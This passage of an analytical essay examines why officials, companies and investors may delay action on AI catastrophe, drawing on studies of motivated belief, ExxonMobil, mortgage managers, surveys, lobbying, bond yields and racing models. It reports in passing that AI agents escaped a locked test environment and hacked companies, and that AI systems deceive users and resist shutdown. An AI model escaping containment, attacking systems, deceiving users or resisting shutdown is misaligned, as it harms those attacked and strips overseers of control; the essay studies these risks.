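(1 − q)(θH − θL) < (1 − α)(−θL).

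Here q is the chance that the project is sound, θH and θL are its values when sound and unsound, and α is the share of a person's result that depends on his own choice. The left side measures the ordinary appeal of believing good news, and the right side measures the harm from other people's denial, which a person can put out of mind by joining in the denial. In the example, the left side is 0.2 × 20 = 4 and the right side is 0.8 × 10 = 8. The condition would fail if less than 40% of each manager's result depended on his colleagues.

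Even when the condition is met, whether both patterns can last depends on how strongly people feel about the future. With these numbers, both last only if those feelings carry about 21% to 30% as much weight as the result. Collective denial collapses below that range, and realism collapses above it.

Denial spreads only when it hurts other people. When a bank's staff stay cheerful about ordinary, safe loans in a mild recession, they help their colleagues, who then find the bad news easier to accept. Bénabou regards such cheerfulness as healthy morale. Denial also tends to spread from leaders to subordinates, because a leader's mistakes affect subordinates more than their mistakes affect the leader.

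Bénabou also finds that warnings can backfire. Worse news can bring a group out of denial, but it can also push a realistic group into denial when its members' fates are closely tied or their earlier outlook was very good. Bénabou expects collective delusion to be most common in ventures with new and complex technology, a likely profit and a small chance of disaster, especially if the participants cannot easily leave. Frontier AI companies seem to fit this description. If the danger is real and a company's rivals will carry on regardless, accepting the truth frightens its staff without giving them much control over the outcome.

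The model shows that collective denial is possible among people who each respond sensibly to their own feelings, but not how common it is. When he wrote, Bénabou knew of no formal study of motivated thinking across a whole firm or market, so he relied on experiments with individuals and on inquiries into failures such as NASA's shuttle accidents and the collapse of the energy company Enron. He concludes from the model that organisations should protect dissenters before bad news arrives, because afterwards everyone may agree to silence them.

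### What ExxonMobil's scientists knew

In 2015 journalists published internal documents showing that Exxon's scientists had warned its executives about global warming since at least 1977. The company merged with Mobil in 1999 to form ExxonMobil. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) tested how accurate the scientists' forecasts had been.

They searched 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers by company researchers, and found 12 that projected future temperatures. Seven were memos from 1977 to 1985, and five were published papers from 1985 to 2003. The 12 documents contained 16 projections. Company scientists had built or run the models for 12 of the projections, usually with academics, and had taken the other four from outside research.

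The researchers compared each projection with the temperatures that followed, up to 2019 at the latest. Ten of the 16 agreed with the observed warming within the margin of error. Some projections used the wrong greenhouse gas levels, which is a different mistake from misunderstanding the climate. When the researchers corrected for this, 12 of the 16 agreed.

| | ExxonMobil's 16 projections | 18 academic and government projections |
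|---|---|---|
| Average warming per decade | 0.20°C | 0.19°C |
| Average skill score | 67% | 69% |
| Published | 1977–2003 | 1970–2007 |

A skill score of 100% means a perfect match, and a score below zero means the forecast did worse than assuming no change in temperature. The forecasts that the NASA scientist James Hansen gave Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66% on the simpler of the two comparisons. ExxonMobil's scientists also estimated when people would be able to detect human-caused warming, and their median estimate was the year 2000, give or take five years. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, announced in 1995 that it had detected a human influence.

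In public, the company took a different position. A 1988 memo proposed to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions". In 2000 the company's chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that science could not yet confirm that fossil fuels had caused any significant warming. His successor, Rex Tillerson, said in 2015 that nobody really knew how the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450, because the models were not good enough. Exxon's own 1982 projection implied a temperature difference of 1.3°C between those two levels.

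This comes close to the test of comparing equally informed decision-makers with different stakes. ExxonMobil's scientists and university scientists made nearly the same forecasts, with similar margins of uncertainty. But university scientists tried to tell the public what they knew, while ExxonMobil stressed doubt. The forecasts rule out ignorance among the company's experts as the reason, but the cost of climate policy to an oil company can explain the difference.

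The evidence that Exxon's executives believed the forecasts is weaker than the evidence that its scientists did. Managers received the forecasts, including one in a 1982 briefing that circulated widely among them, but they may not have believed them. The memos end in 1985, and most of the public statements that Supran and colleagues quote date from 1997 or later. In the years between, an executive could have persuaded himself that the company's scientists were wrong, or accepted the warming but doubted that it would do much harm.

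The company also published some of the accurate projections in the open literature, so it did not keep all of this knowledge secret. Any memos that have not become public may point the other way. Two of the three researchers had helped plaintiffs in lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns urging investors to sell shares in those companies, and Supran and colleagues had funding from the Rockefeller Family Fund. Anyone can check the projections against the temperature record, so these ties cast less doubt on the scores than on claims about the company's intentions.

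The study does not estimate how long the company's public doubts delayed climate policy. To the extent that they did, economic interests explain why the company resisted, and misperception explains why some voters and legislators waited, since the company had helped to mislead them.

### What mortgage managers did with their own homes

Before the 2008 financial crisis, American banks bundled home loans and sold investors shares in the payments, a business called securitisation. House prices in 20 large metropolitan areas doubled between 2000 and 2006, then fell by more than 30%. Many people concluded that insiders had seen the crash coming and kept selling anyway, and the official US inquiry wrote that "alarm bells were clanging inside financial institutions".

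In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) tested this by examining what the insiders did with their own money. A manager may knowingly sell bad mortgages to earn a bonus, but has a strong reason not to overpay for their own house. The researchers selected 400 mid-level managers, such as traders and vice presidents, from the registration list for the industry's largest conference, held in Las Vegas in early 2006. They then traced the managers' homes through public property records from 2000 to 2010.

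They compared these managers with two groups who had no special knowledge of housing. One was 400 stock analysts who covered large companies other than homebuilders. The analysts worked for firms similar to the managers' and also had rising incomes. The other was 400 lawyers from outside real estate, matched to the managers by age and location. The table shows 2005, the boom year when the managers and analysts differed most.

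| | Homes sold and not replaced, per 100 homeowners | Second homes bought or moves to a dearer home, per 100 homeowners | Return on homes and cash, 2000–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securitisation managers | 2.4 | 12.1 | 32.8% |
| Share analysts | 4.4 | 7.0 | 34.9% |
| Lawyers | 6.0 | 8.2 | 35.7% |

If the managers had foreseen a crash, they should have sold homes, or at least stopped buying them. They sold less often than the other groups that year and bought more. After adjusting for age and for owning several homes, the difference in purchases was statistically significant between managers and analysts, but not between managers and lawyers. The managers' adjusted return was 4.5 percentage points below the analysts', and 2.7 points of this came from which homes they traded and when. The return includes an assumed amount of cash for each person, so that borrowing would not distort the comparison.

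Bigger bonuses could explain some of the buying. The average income of managers who bought homes rose from about $246,000 before the boom to $339,000 during it. But managers who expected housing to crash should also have expected their bonuses to end, and so should have bought cheaper homes relative to their income. On average, the managers' homes cost 3.2 times their income before the boom and 3.4 times during it. Cheng and colleagues warn that their income data are noisy.

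The managers did sell slightly more homes than the others in 2007 and 2008. Most of that difference seems to come from people who lost their jobs, which suggests they sold more out of need than because they expected prices to fall.

Cheng and colleagues could not see the managers' other investments, so some may have bet against housing elsewhere, although this was difficult and expensive. The study also provides little evidence about chief executives, or about what managers thought of subprime loans, which went to borrowers with poor credit. The choice of sample may also have affected the results, because a manager who foresaw the crash and left the industry in 2005 would probably not have attended the Las Vegas conference from which the sample was drawn.

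Someone can know that particular loans are bad and still believe that house prices across the country will not fall. Lawsuits have turned up emails in which bank staff called their own products garbage, and other studies found that securitisation made lenders less careful about whom they lent to. Interests explain that carelessness well, but not why the same people bought second homes at the top of the market. Cheng and colleagues suggest that careless lending and misplaced confidence in house prices reinforced each other, since lending to someone who may not repay looks less reckless if the lender expects the house to keep gaining value.

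### Was the managers' mistake motivated?

The people with the most at stake in mortgages seem to have been the most optimistic. In the sample, 161 managers worked for firms that created and sold mortgage securities, and 239 worked for firms that bought them. Managers at the selling firms did about 6 percentage points worse in their own home trading than managers at the buying firms. Managers at the firms whose shares fell furthest in the crisis also did worse than those at the strongest firms. If the sellers had been deliberately deceiving buyers, we would expect the opposite, because sellers who knew the truth should have protected themselves.

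A preliminary version of the paper, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2012), found that real estate lawyers did better with their homes than the managers. People who knew property well but depended less on the mortgage boom may therefore have seen the danger more clearly. The finding deserves little weight, though, because the published article uses lawyers from other fields instead.

Bénabou cites two further signs. Banks kept many of the securities on their own books and lost heavily on them. Their analysts had estimated the effects of falling house prices fairly well, but thought such a fall very unlikely even after it had begun. At Bear Stearns, an investment bank that collapsed in 2008, employees held 30% of the shares until the last day.

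This evidence fits motivated misperception, but it also fits a simpler explanation. People who were optimistic about housing may have chosen to work in mortgages, and the most optimistic may have joined the most aggressive firms. The managers chose their jobs, unlike the buyers and sellers in Mayraz's experiment, whose roles he assigned. Cheng and colleagues say their tests cannot show why the managers were unaware of the bubble, and they leave open the possibility that even a perfectly rational person might have missed it.

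The oil and mortgage cases may differ because the insiders' interests depended on different people's beliefs. Warming would do much of its damage decades later and to other people, so an oil executive could know about it without much distress. The threat to the company was that voters and regulators would come to believe it. A mortgage manager's job, shares and home all depended on rising prices, so a fall would hurt him personally, and his colleagues' purchases were making the problem worse. Bénabou expects people to deceive themselves under these conditions.

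The contrast between the studies calls for caution because one examined what scientists wrote and the other examined what traders bought. Neither observed the private beliefs of senior leaders.

### The charge that AI companies exaggerate the danger

Oil companies gained by downplaying a danger, whereas critics accuse AI companies of exaggerating one to attract investment or to win rules that burden their competitors.

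People who agree on little else make this accusation. The investor Marc Andreessen, who wants light regulation, argued in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that some executives who call for rules hope for a protected cartel. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to capture regulators. Sasha Luccioni, an AI researcher, and Travis LaCroix, a philosopher, are critics of the technology industry. In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026), they describe alarm about AI as a moral panic, meaning public outrage out of proportion to the harm. Moral panics usually target a marginal group, but they think the leaders and investors of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are encouraging this one.

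Their reasoning about investment is plausible. Saying that an AI system could destroy civilisation implies that it is extremely powerful and therefore valuable, whereas saying that cigarettes kill doesn't make them sound like a better product. Luccioni and LaCroix add that fear of a distant catastrophe distracts from present harms, and that executives who issue warnings also ask for huge sums of capital, subsidised energy and looser environmental rules so that they can build faster than China. On this view, a company that believed its own warnings would not build so quickly.

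That last point is the strongest part of the case, though a company might also hurry because it expects less careful rivals to get there first. The rest of the evidence is thin. Luccioni and LaCroix interpret company statements and show who could benefit, but they do not measure whether warnings attract investment. Calling the alarm a panic also assumes that the danger is small, which is itself disputed. They name company leaders and investors as the main source of catastrophic claims, but acknowledge that some of the field's most revered researchers have issued the same warning.

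Warnings can also cost a company money. They may frighten customers, strengthen the case for holding the company liable and lead to regulations it does not want. Whether the publicity is worth more than these costs is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs between a young company looking for investors and an established one protecting its products.

Disagreement about the danger seems to be more than a contest between salespeople and honest critics. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used AI language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews. It found 209 conclusions about existential risk from AI, 106 of them pessimistic and 87 optimistic. The two sides mostly disagreed about forecasts and about what causes what.

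For example, Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both considered human extinction unacceptable and agreed about the current state of the technology, but they disagreed about how fast AI would improve and whether people could recover from failures. LeCun, the optimist, worked for Meta at the time, and Yampolskiy worked for a university, the opposite of what the charge would suggest.

This reply is only partial, because Koçak and colleagues make no claims about speakers' motives, and an insincere speaker can give a detailed argument. Their method also had to fill in unstated premises for 76% of the conclusions in the whole collection. Still, their work suggests that much of the dispute is about claims outsiders can examine without knowing why anyone made them.

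The accusation about competitors depends even less on exaggeration, because a company that wants costly rules for its rivals can point to a real danger as easily as an invented one. Andreessen borrowed an old comparison with American Prohibition, which Baptists supported because they thought alcohol was harmful and bootleggers supported because a ban was good for business. The bootleggers' profits had no bearing on whether alcohol was harmful. The AI companies' lobbying record gives this accusation only mixed support.

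A motive to exaggerate should make people trust a warning less, but it does not make the warning evidence of safety. Suppose someone estimates the risk of a catastrophe at 5% from independent evidence. If a company is equally likely to warn of it whether or not the danger is real, its warning should leave the estimate at 5%. If the company is twice as likely to warn when the danger is real as when it is not, the estimate should rise to about 9.5%.

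The ExxonMobil study shows how researchers could test the charge, by comparing an AI company's public warnings with its internal forecasts from the same months. Calmer private forecasts would show that the company was exaggerating the danger, and more alarming ones would show that it was understating it, as ExxonMobil did. A company could also do both at once, exaggerating the capabilities of future AI systems to impress investors while understating those of its current products to avoid worrying customers and regulators.

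## What people who decide about AI believe about the risk

Few officials publish what they privately think about AI, and outsiders cannot yet compare AI companies' warnings with their internal forecasts. Surveys, public statements, signatures and bond prices are weaker evidence, but they can help to show whether people are unaware of the risk, don't believe in it, or believe in it but don't act. A briefing can inform people who are unaware, but those who have heard the warning and rejected it need stronger evidence. If people already accept the warning, their delay must come from conflicting interests, a lack of power or slow institutions.

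### US national security practitioners

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma et al., 2026) reports a survey of 111 people with experience in fields such as defence, intelligence, diplomacy and technology policy. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, ran the survey with help from the Forecasting Research Institute. It invited 350 people through professional contacts and participants' suggestions, and offered each $150 for finishing. Of the 111 who finished, 87% had served in the US government, for a median of ten years. A third of those had worked in the Executive Office of the President, which includes the National Security Council.

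About 26% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, and 40% saw at least a 5% chance, according to *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's announcement of the survey results. Asked how high a chance of catastrophe would be tolerable if it let the country lead in AI, about 35% said less than 1%, 12% said 20% or more, and 24% were too uncertain to say.

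The think tank's headline result was that 61% put the risk at or above the limit they thought society should accept. That is about 34 people, because only 56 gave definite answers to both questions. Of those 56, 45% chose a higher range for the risk than for their limit, 16% chose the same range and 39% chose a lower one. Only the 45% clearly thought the risk was above their limit, because people who chose the same range twice may still have put it below. For example, someone who put the risk at 1.5% and would tolerate 4% would have chosen the range from 1% to 5% both times.

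The sample probably leans towards concern as well. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that recruiting through contacts may have over-represented people who already considered AI an important policy issue. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the survey, published a statement in 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely. The think tank says its supporters do not determine its conclusions. The survey is therefore good evidence that many experienced officials take the danger seriously, but not of how common that view is in government.

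The respondents' median estimate of the chance that AI would be operating outside human control within ten years was 33%, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 15% to 75%. Since far fewer expected a catastrophe, even by 2050, many must think that losing control would do limited damage, or have understood the question loosely. The announcement misreported this result as "33% expected that scenario", as if a third of respondents had predicted it. At least half of the respondents put the chance at 33% or lower, but one of the survey's authors said at the launch event that they were "very confident" it would happen, according to *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026).

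Ignorance may explain inaction by the respondents' colleagues, though it cannot explain inaction by the respondents themselves. In written comments, almost all respondents agreed that the national security community underestimates how fast AI is improving. "They think they have time to act, react, and plan," one wrote. Such underestimation resembles the forecasting errors described earlier, although specialists often think that everyone else neglects their subject.

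Respondents also described obstacles that would remain even if everyone believed the warning. They knew of no process for deciding how to respond to signs that control of an AI system had been lost. When asked about the biggest gaps in defending against AI threats, 59% chose the speed of response and 48% chose legal and regulatory frameworks. Many complained that the government has too few technical experts to test AI systems itself, so it depends on what companies tell it. This helps explain disbelief, because officials who cannot check a warning have to decide whether to trust someone with a stake in whether they believe it.

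Some leaders have weighed the danger and decided to accept it. In its AI strategy of January 2026, the Pentagon wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The survey's respondents were more cautious, with only 2% strongly prioritising speed over safety, 12% strongly prioritising safety and 38% wanting a balance. The Pentagon's position may reflect a lower estimate of the danger or a greater fear of falling behind China, but it is impossible to tell which from a public strategy.

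The survey closed on 15 July 2026, six days before OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Surveying the same people again would be a good test of whether a warning event changes officials' beliefs.

### Members of Congress

An analysis from January 2026 attempted to cover every member of Congress. One AI language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, searched for members' public statements about AI. Another, GPT-4o, then scored how seriously each member took the prospect of AI with general human-level abilities, how much they worried about a threat to humanity, and how much they focused on competition with China.

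The search found no substantial statements from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress. Only about 20 members seemed to take human-level AI seriously. The creator listed 21 and judged 11 of them clearly worried about catastrophe: eight Democrats, two Republicans and one independent. Another seven, six of them Republicans, worried mainly about losing a race to China.

When language models score beliefs, the result depends on how the instructions define concern. Here, the instructions defined it as concern about a risk to all of humanity rather than just to the United States, so a member who feared an AI-designed pathogen attack on American cities might have scored low. A model may also score a dramatic phrase in a speech as if it were a settled belief. The creator called the scores noisy, spot-checked some of them and found at least one slightly inaccurate quotation. The error would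 have been easier to estimate if several people had independently scored the same statements.

Even perfect scoring could not reveal what silent members think. They may never have considered the subject, may think the danger is imaginary, or may be worried but see no advantage in saying so. *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, an online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, cites an AI policy adviser who said in June 2025 that Congress generally did not seem to believe companies that said they were building superintelligence. This evidence is one unnamed person's impression, reported by campaigners who want much stricter limits on AI.

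Three of the most worried members of Congress have technical backgrounds. Bill Foster is a physicist who worked with neural networks in the 1990s, Ted Lieu has a computer science degree, and Don Beyer enrolled in a master's programme in machine learning while in office. Beyer has said that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction should not be ignored. The three members' backgrounds fit the misperception account, since they suggest that members worry more when they understand the technology better. But this is a very small sample, and Beyer may have started studying because he was already worried.

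Misperception therefore remains a plausible reason for delay in much of Congress, at least up to early 2026. It is a less convincing explanation for the delay among members who expect very powerful AI and want the United States to build it first. They may accept that it is dangerous but think American restraint would prevent little of the harm, because China would keep developing it.

### Legislators briefed by ControlAI

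ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, has tried to change legislators' beliefs. It began briefing British parliamentarians in late 2024. By early 2026 it had given more than 140 briefings, and over 100 parliamentarians had signed its statement.

ControlAI reports that many parliamentarians knew little about the subject. They were surprised to learn that no engineer had programmed AI systems to deceive users or resist being shut down, and that experts did not know how to prevent this behaviour. Most had only two to five staff to cover every issue. How a meeting went depended less on the legislator's party than on whether they had a background in computing or an interest in other problems that require cooperation. Parliamentary staff had warned that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction", but some people did. The official who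 told Nathan and Hyams that such talk would seem "too far out" may therefore have overestimated the stigma, or the stigma may have faded since then.

The forum user lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI's campaign with eight others in Britain. They report that by 5 May 2026, 125 parliamentarians had signed after more than 160 meetings, though some signed without a meeting. Of the signatories, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the two chambers, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures. About 7% of MPs had signed. Among politicians who did not already support the cause when they met ControlAI, about 48.5% went on to sign.

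That rate probably overstates how persuasive the briefings were. Politicians who agree to a meeting about AI are likely to be more sympathetic than those who refuse, and nobody measured their beliefs before and after. ControlAI could have tested the effect by briefing a random half of the willing politicians first and comparing them with the rest. A politician could also sign without much belief in catastrophe, mainly because they want the government to keep its promise of binding regulation. The statement includes that request, along with a note that experts and company leaders have called extinction risk a priority and a warning that superintelligence would compromise national and global security.

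These sources also have reason to favour ControlAI. ControlAI is judging its own work, and lgonza and the co-author belong to a group that some ControlAI staff founded. The two acknowledge that ControlAI commented on their draft before publication.

Parliamentary activity followed, but it had produced no new law by May 2026. The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence. In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. The amendment, which ControlAI had helped to draft, would let a minister order the shutdown of AI systems or data centres in an emergency, such as a serious threat to critical infrastructure. Eleven MPs from three parties supported it, but the Commons had not considered it by early May. In Canada, one ControlAI employee met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, and several hearings on superintelligence followed.

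Laws normally take longer than 16 months to pass, so it would be too early to conclude that new information had failed to change policy. Friends of the Earth began campaigning for a British climate law in May 2005 and won the support of 412 MPs, but the Climate Change Act did not become law until November 2008. That campaign had far more staff, and climate change was already a familiar issue.

Most of the legislators ControlAI persuaded also had little power to act. Ministers control most of the government's agenda, and the AI industry has much better access to them. lgonza and the co-author count at least 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry and its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI. At the technology department, meetings with industry outnumbered meetings with everyone else by almost nine to one. The figures do not show what anyone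 said in the meetings or what ministers believed. Not knowing about the risk may well explain why many backbench MPs ignored AI before 2025, but not why those who have since signed the statement have not passed a law.

### Company executives

The heads of several AI companies have said that the risk from AI is high. In September 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic said there was a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly". Earlier that year Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said there was a 20% chance of annihilation. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, gave no figure but called the underlying risk "actually pretty high", according to Yudkowsky and Soares' supplement. He expected people to work harder to prevent a catastrophe as the risk rose.

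These figures are hard to compare. Musk's is for human extinction, while the other is for an outcome that goes very badly, which could include many other disasters. Neither man gave a precise definition or deadline. Executives may also exaggerate to impress investors. But they can hardly be unaware of a danger they describe in public, so if misperception explains their companies' delays, they must either privately disbelieve their own warnings or overrate their ability to manage the risk.

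An executive can also believe a high estimate and still find it profitable to wait. A 25% chance spread evenly over ten years is about 2.8% a year. In the first section's invented example, that risk is high enough to justify the remedy for society as a whole, but a decision-maker who bore most of the cost and little of the loss would act only if the risk reached 12% a year.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, seems to have changed his public position after his company's agents attacked Hugging Face. He called the attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He later said that companies might have to pace AI development to give society time to prepare. Altman had known about the theoretical danger for years, so the attack may have made it more vivid without teaching him anything new.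 The attack also threatened OpenAI's reputation, which gave him a new incentive to be cautious.

### Employees who signed and employees who left

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They warned of "a real risk" that AI development would accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the systems, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*).

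The letter had 1,134 signatures at launch, and Fortune (2026) soon counted more than 1,200. The signers include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind. Some people who run research therefore share the concern of those who study its dangers. Because people chose whether to sign, the letter does not show what most employees think.

Signing did not require much sacrifice either. The letter asked for the ability to slow down if necessary, rather than for an immediate pause, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, according to the blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signers, almost a quarter, withheld their names, according to a copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Some may have feared consequences at work, while others may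 have wanted privacy.

Giving up money is stronger evidence of belief than signing a letter. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly as AI became more powerful. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected this to cost him shares that made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later gave up its claim to such shares, so he kept his, but his willingness to lose them makes it hard to dismiss his warning as promotion for the company.

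A few costly departures do not show how many employees share the fear. Some who stay may hope to reduce the danger from inside, or expect someone less careful to replace them. But ignorance or disbelief among those who signed is a poor explanation for why their companies continue. Most employees cannot set their company's pace, and the executives who signed face competitors who might not slow down.

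### What bond yields can reveal about investors

Investors fund much of the AI industry's growth, and their trades may reveal beliefs they would not state. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, looked for such beliefs in the prices of US government bonds. A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer gets by holding the bond until it pays out. For example, a bond that pays $100 in ten years and costs $67.56 today yields 4%. If investors bid its price up to $68.21, its yield falls to 3.9%.

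Economic theory predicts that inflation-adjusted yields should rise if people expect AI to make them much richer, and also if they think they may not survive it. Either belief gives people less reason to save, so borrowers must offer them a higher return. Suppose investors would accept 4% if they were sure to be alive to collect the money. If they come to believe there is a 1% chance of human extinction each year, they need about 5.05% to get the same expected return. Uncertainty pushes yields down, because people who fear they may become poorer save more and accept a lower return.

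Andrews and Farboodi examined 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term bond yields fell around these dates and stayed lower for about six weeks. For some bonds, the average fall was more than 0.1 percentage points. To test this result, they compared the release dates with random dates from the same years, repeated the analysis without the most influential releases, and controlled for other economic news. The fall usually remained, but in some checks it was not statistically significant.

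They then divided the releases using Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. A release counted as good news for AI progress if forecasters moved the expected arrival of general AI earlier around that date, and as bad news if they moved it later. Yields fell mainly around the good-news releases. This makes it more likely that investors were reacting to AI. It also suggests that investors think AI could change the whole economy, since government bonds have no direct connection with AI companies' profits.

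It is harder to explain why yields fell. In a simple model, the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by about 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.098 points. An extreme outcome could be extinction or an economy so productive that nobody lacks anything. If the reductions in that chance simply added up over 30 releases, they would total about 2.9 points, so investors would have needed to put the yearly chance at 2.9% or more in November 2022, which is hard to believe. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) makes a similar point about releases in 2023 and 2024, which together would have lowered yields by 1.5 percentage points, from an average of about 4.25%.

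Several other explanations do not require investors to have become pessimistic about growth or calmer about extinction:

- AI may enrich people who already save much of their income and put some of it into safe bonds.
- Faster growth may improve the government's finances and make its debt safer, as *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* argues.
- Investors may fear a disaster that leaves the government able to pay its debts, which would make safe bonds more valuable.

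The most important possibility here is a disaster that kills millions without ending humanity. Fear of such a disaster could lower yields, while fear of extinction would raise them, so the two could partly cancel out. Uncertainty plays only a small role in Andrews and Farboodi's simple model, which counts somewhat against this explanation, but they say they cannot tell from their data which explanation is right.

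Yields also show how investors' beliefs changed around a release, not what they believed before it. An investor who had always put the yearly risk of extinction at 1%, and learned nothing from a new model, would have no reason to trade. And nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will die out, so a well-informed trader has less incentive to correct a mispricing of extinction risk than a mispricing of next year's profits. So although the study makes it unlikely that investors as a whole ignore AI, they may still misperceive the catastrophic risk.

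### Expecting someone else to prevent the disaster

People can also judge the technical danger correctly but be wrong about who will deal with it. Yudkowsky and Soares' supplement describes policymakers in Washington who think AI companies have their systems under control, and people in the industry who say regulation will fix the problem. This evidence is anecdotal and comes from campaigners, but Pichai has publicly reasoned in a similar way, expressing confidence that people would rally against a growing risk.

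Suppose that officials and executives both know there is a 2% yearly chance of catastrophe if nobody acts, but each group expects the other to prevent three-quarters of the danger. Both then act as if the risk were 0.5%. In the first section's example, a remedy that costs $50 billion would then seem worth only $25 billion, so even a group that would bear the whole loss and pay the whole cost of the remedy decides to wait. Both groups judge the technology correctly but underestimate the probability of harm, which remains 2% a year because neither acts.

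Surveys could detect this mistake by asking respondents for two estimates, one assuming no further action and one including the action they expect from others. Saeri and colleagues asked their experts to assume no new safeguards. The national security survey asked for an overall chance of catastrophe, so a low answer could mean that a respondent thought AI was fairly safe or that they trusted someone else to make it safe.

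## How AI companies respond, and what competition explains

A company can judge the danger correctly, expect nobody else to remove it, and still keep developing its models. If it slows down alone, it may lose customers to a rival that trains equally dangerous models, and so lose money without making the public safer. Competition can therefore delay action on the risk even when nobody is ignorant or in denial.

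### Two companies that both see the danger

Suppose, as an invented case, that two companies each choose whether to race or slow down. If no catastrophe happens, a company earns one of these amounts:

| | Its rival races | Its rival slows down |
|---|---|---|
| It races | 50 | 100 |
| It slows down | 0 | 45 |

If either company races, there is also a probability q of a catastrophe, which leaves both with −200 instead.

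When both race, each can expect 50(1 − q) − 200q, or 50 − 250q. When both slow down, each gets 45 for certain, so both gain from slowing down together if q is above 2%.

An agreement to slow down may still collapse. A company that breaks it while its rival keeps to it can expect 100(1 − q) − 200q, or 100 − 300q, which is more than the 45 it would get if both slowed down, provided q is below about 18%. At 10%, a company that races alone gets 70, and each gets 25 if both race. In this prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 25 instead of 45.

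If q is above 18%, neither company gains by breaking an agreement to slow down, but they may never reach one. A company that slows down while its rival races earns nothing and faces the same danger, so if it expects its rival to race, it should race too. If q is 20%, a company should slow down only if it is at least 89% sure that its rival will too. At 25% it needs to be 65% sure, and at 30% only 50%. Amodei has publicly put the chance of disaster at 25% and Musk at 20%, both within this range, though they were describing different outcomes. Executives who believed their own figures could therefore keep racing because they didn't trust each other. The payoffs in this example are invented, so the exact thresholds are only illustrative.

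In this game, whether an agreement lasts depends on both the companies' beliefs and their interests. If q is 25% but both companies think it is 10%, correcting the mistake makes a lasting agreement possible. If q is 10% and both know it, more evidence would not help, but an expected penalty of more than 25 for racing alone would keep both companies in the agreement.

The companies may also disagree about q. Suppose one thinks it is 25% and the other thinks it is 5%. The less worried company races whatever the other does, because it misperceives the risk. Competition then makes racing the best choice for the more worried company too. Persuading only the more worried company's staff, who already accept the danger, would achieve nothing.

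The game leaves out some reasons for hope. It assumes that one racing company is as dangerous as two. If one were only half as dangerous, a company that estimated q at more than a third would slow down even if its rival raced. Real companies can also slow down a little, see how their rivals respond, and then decide again.

### When knowing more about rivals raises the risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety level wins. Its project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a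 disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows anyone's ability, including their own. A team that lowers its safety level s by a small amount d raises its chance of winning by d/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth se. But the team already had a 1 in n chance of winning, where n is the number of teams, and in that case lowering safety only adds d to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en). If μ/(en) is 1 or more, every team takes full precautions.

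If every team's ability is public, the ablest team's lead over the runner-up determines how careful it can be. A leader ahead by Δ chooses a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. If it were more careful, the runner-up would gain by cutting corners to overtake it. With e at 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader accepts a 70% chance of disaster.

The formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Teams know nobody's ability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
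|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, μ = 2, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, μ = 0.5, e = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In this model, ignorance is never worse than knowledge. Public information is usually the most dangerous kind, except in the last row, where teams take bigger risks when they know only their own ability, because ability matters little compared with cutting corners on safety and enmity is moderate.

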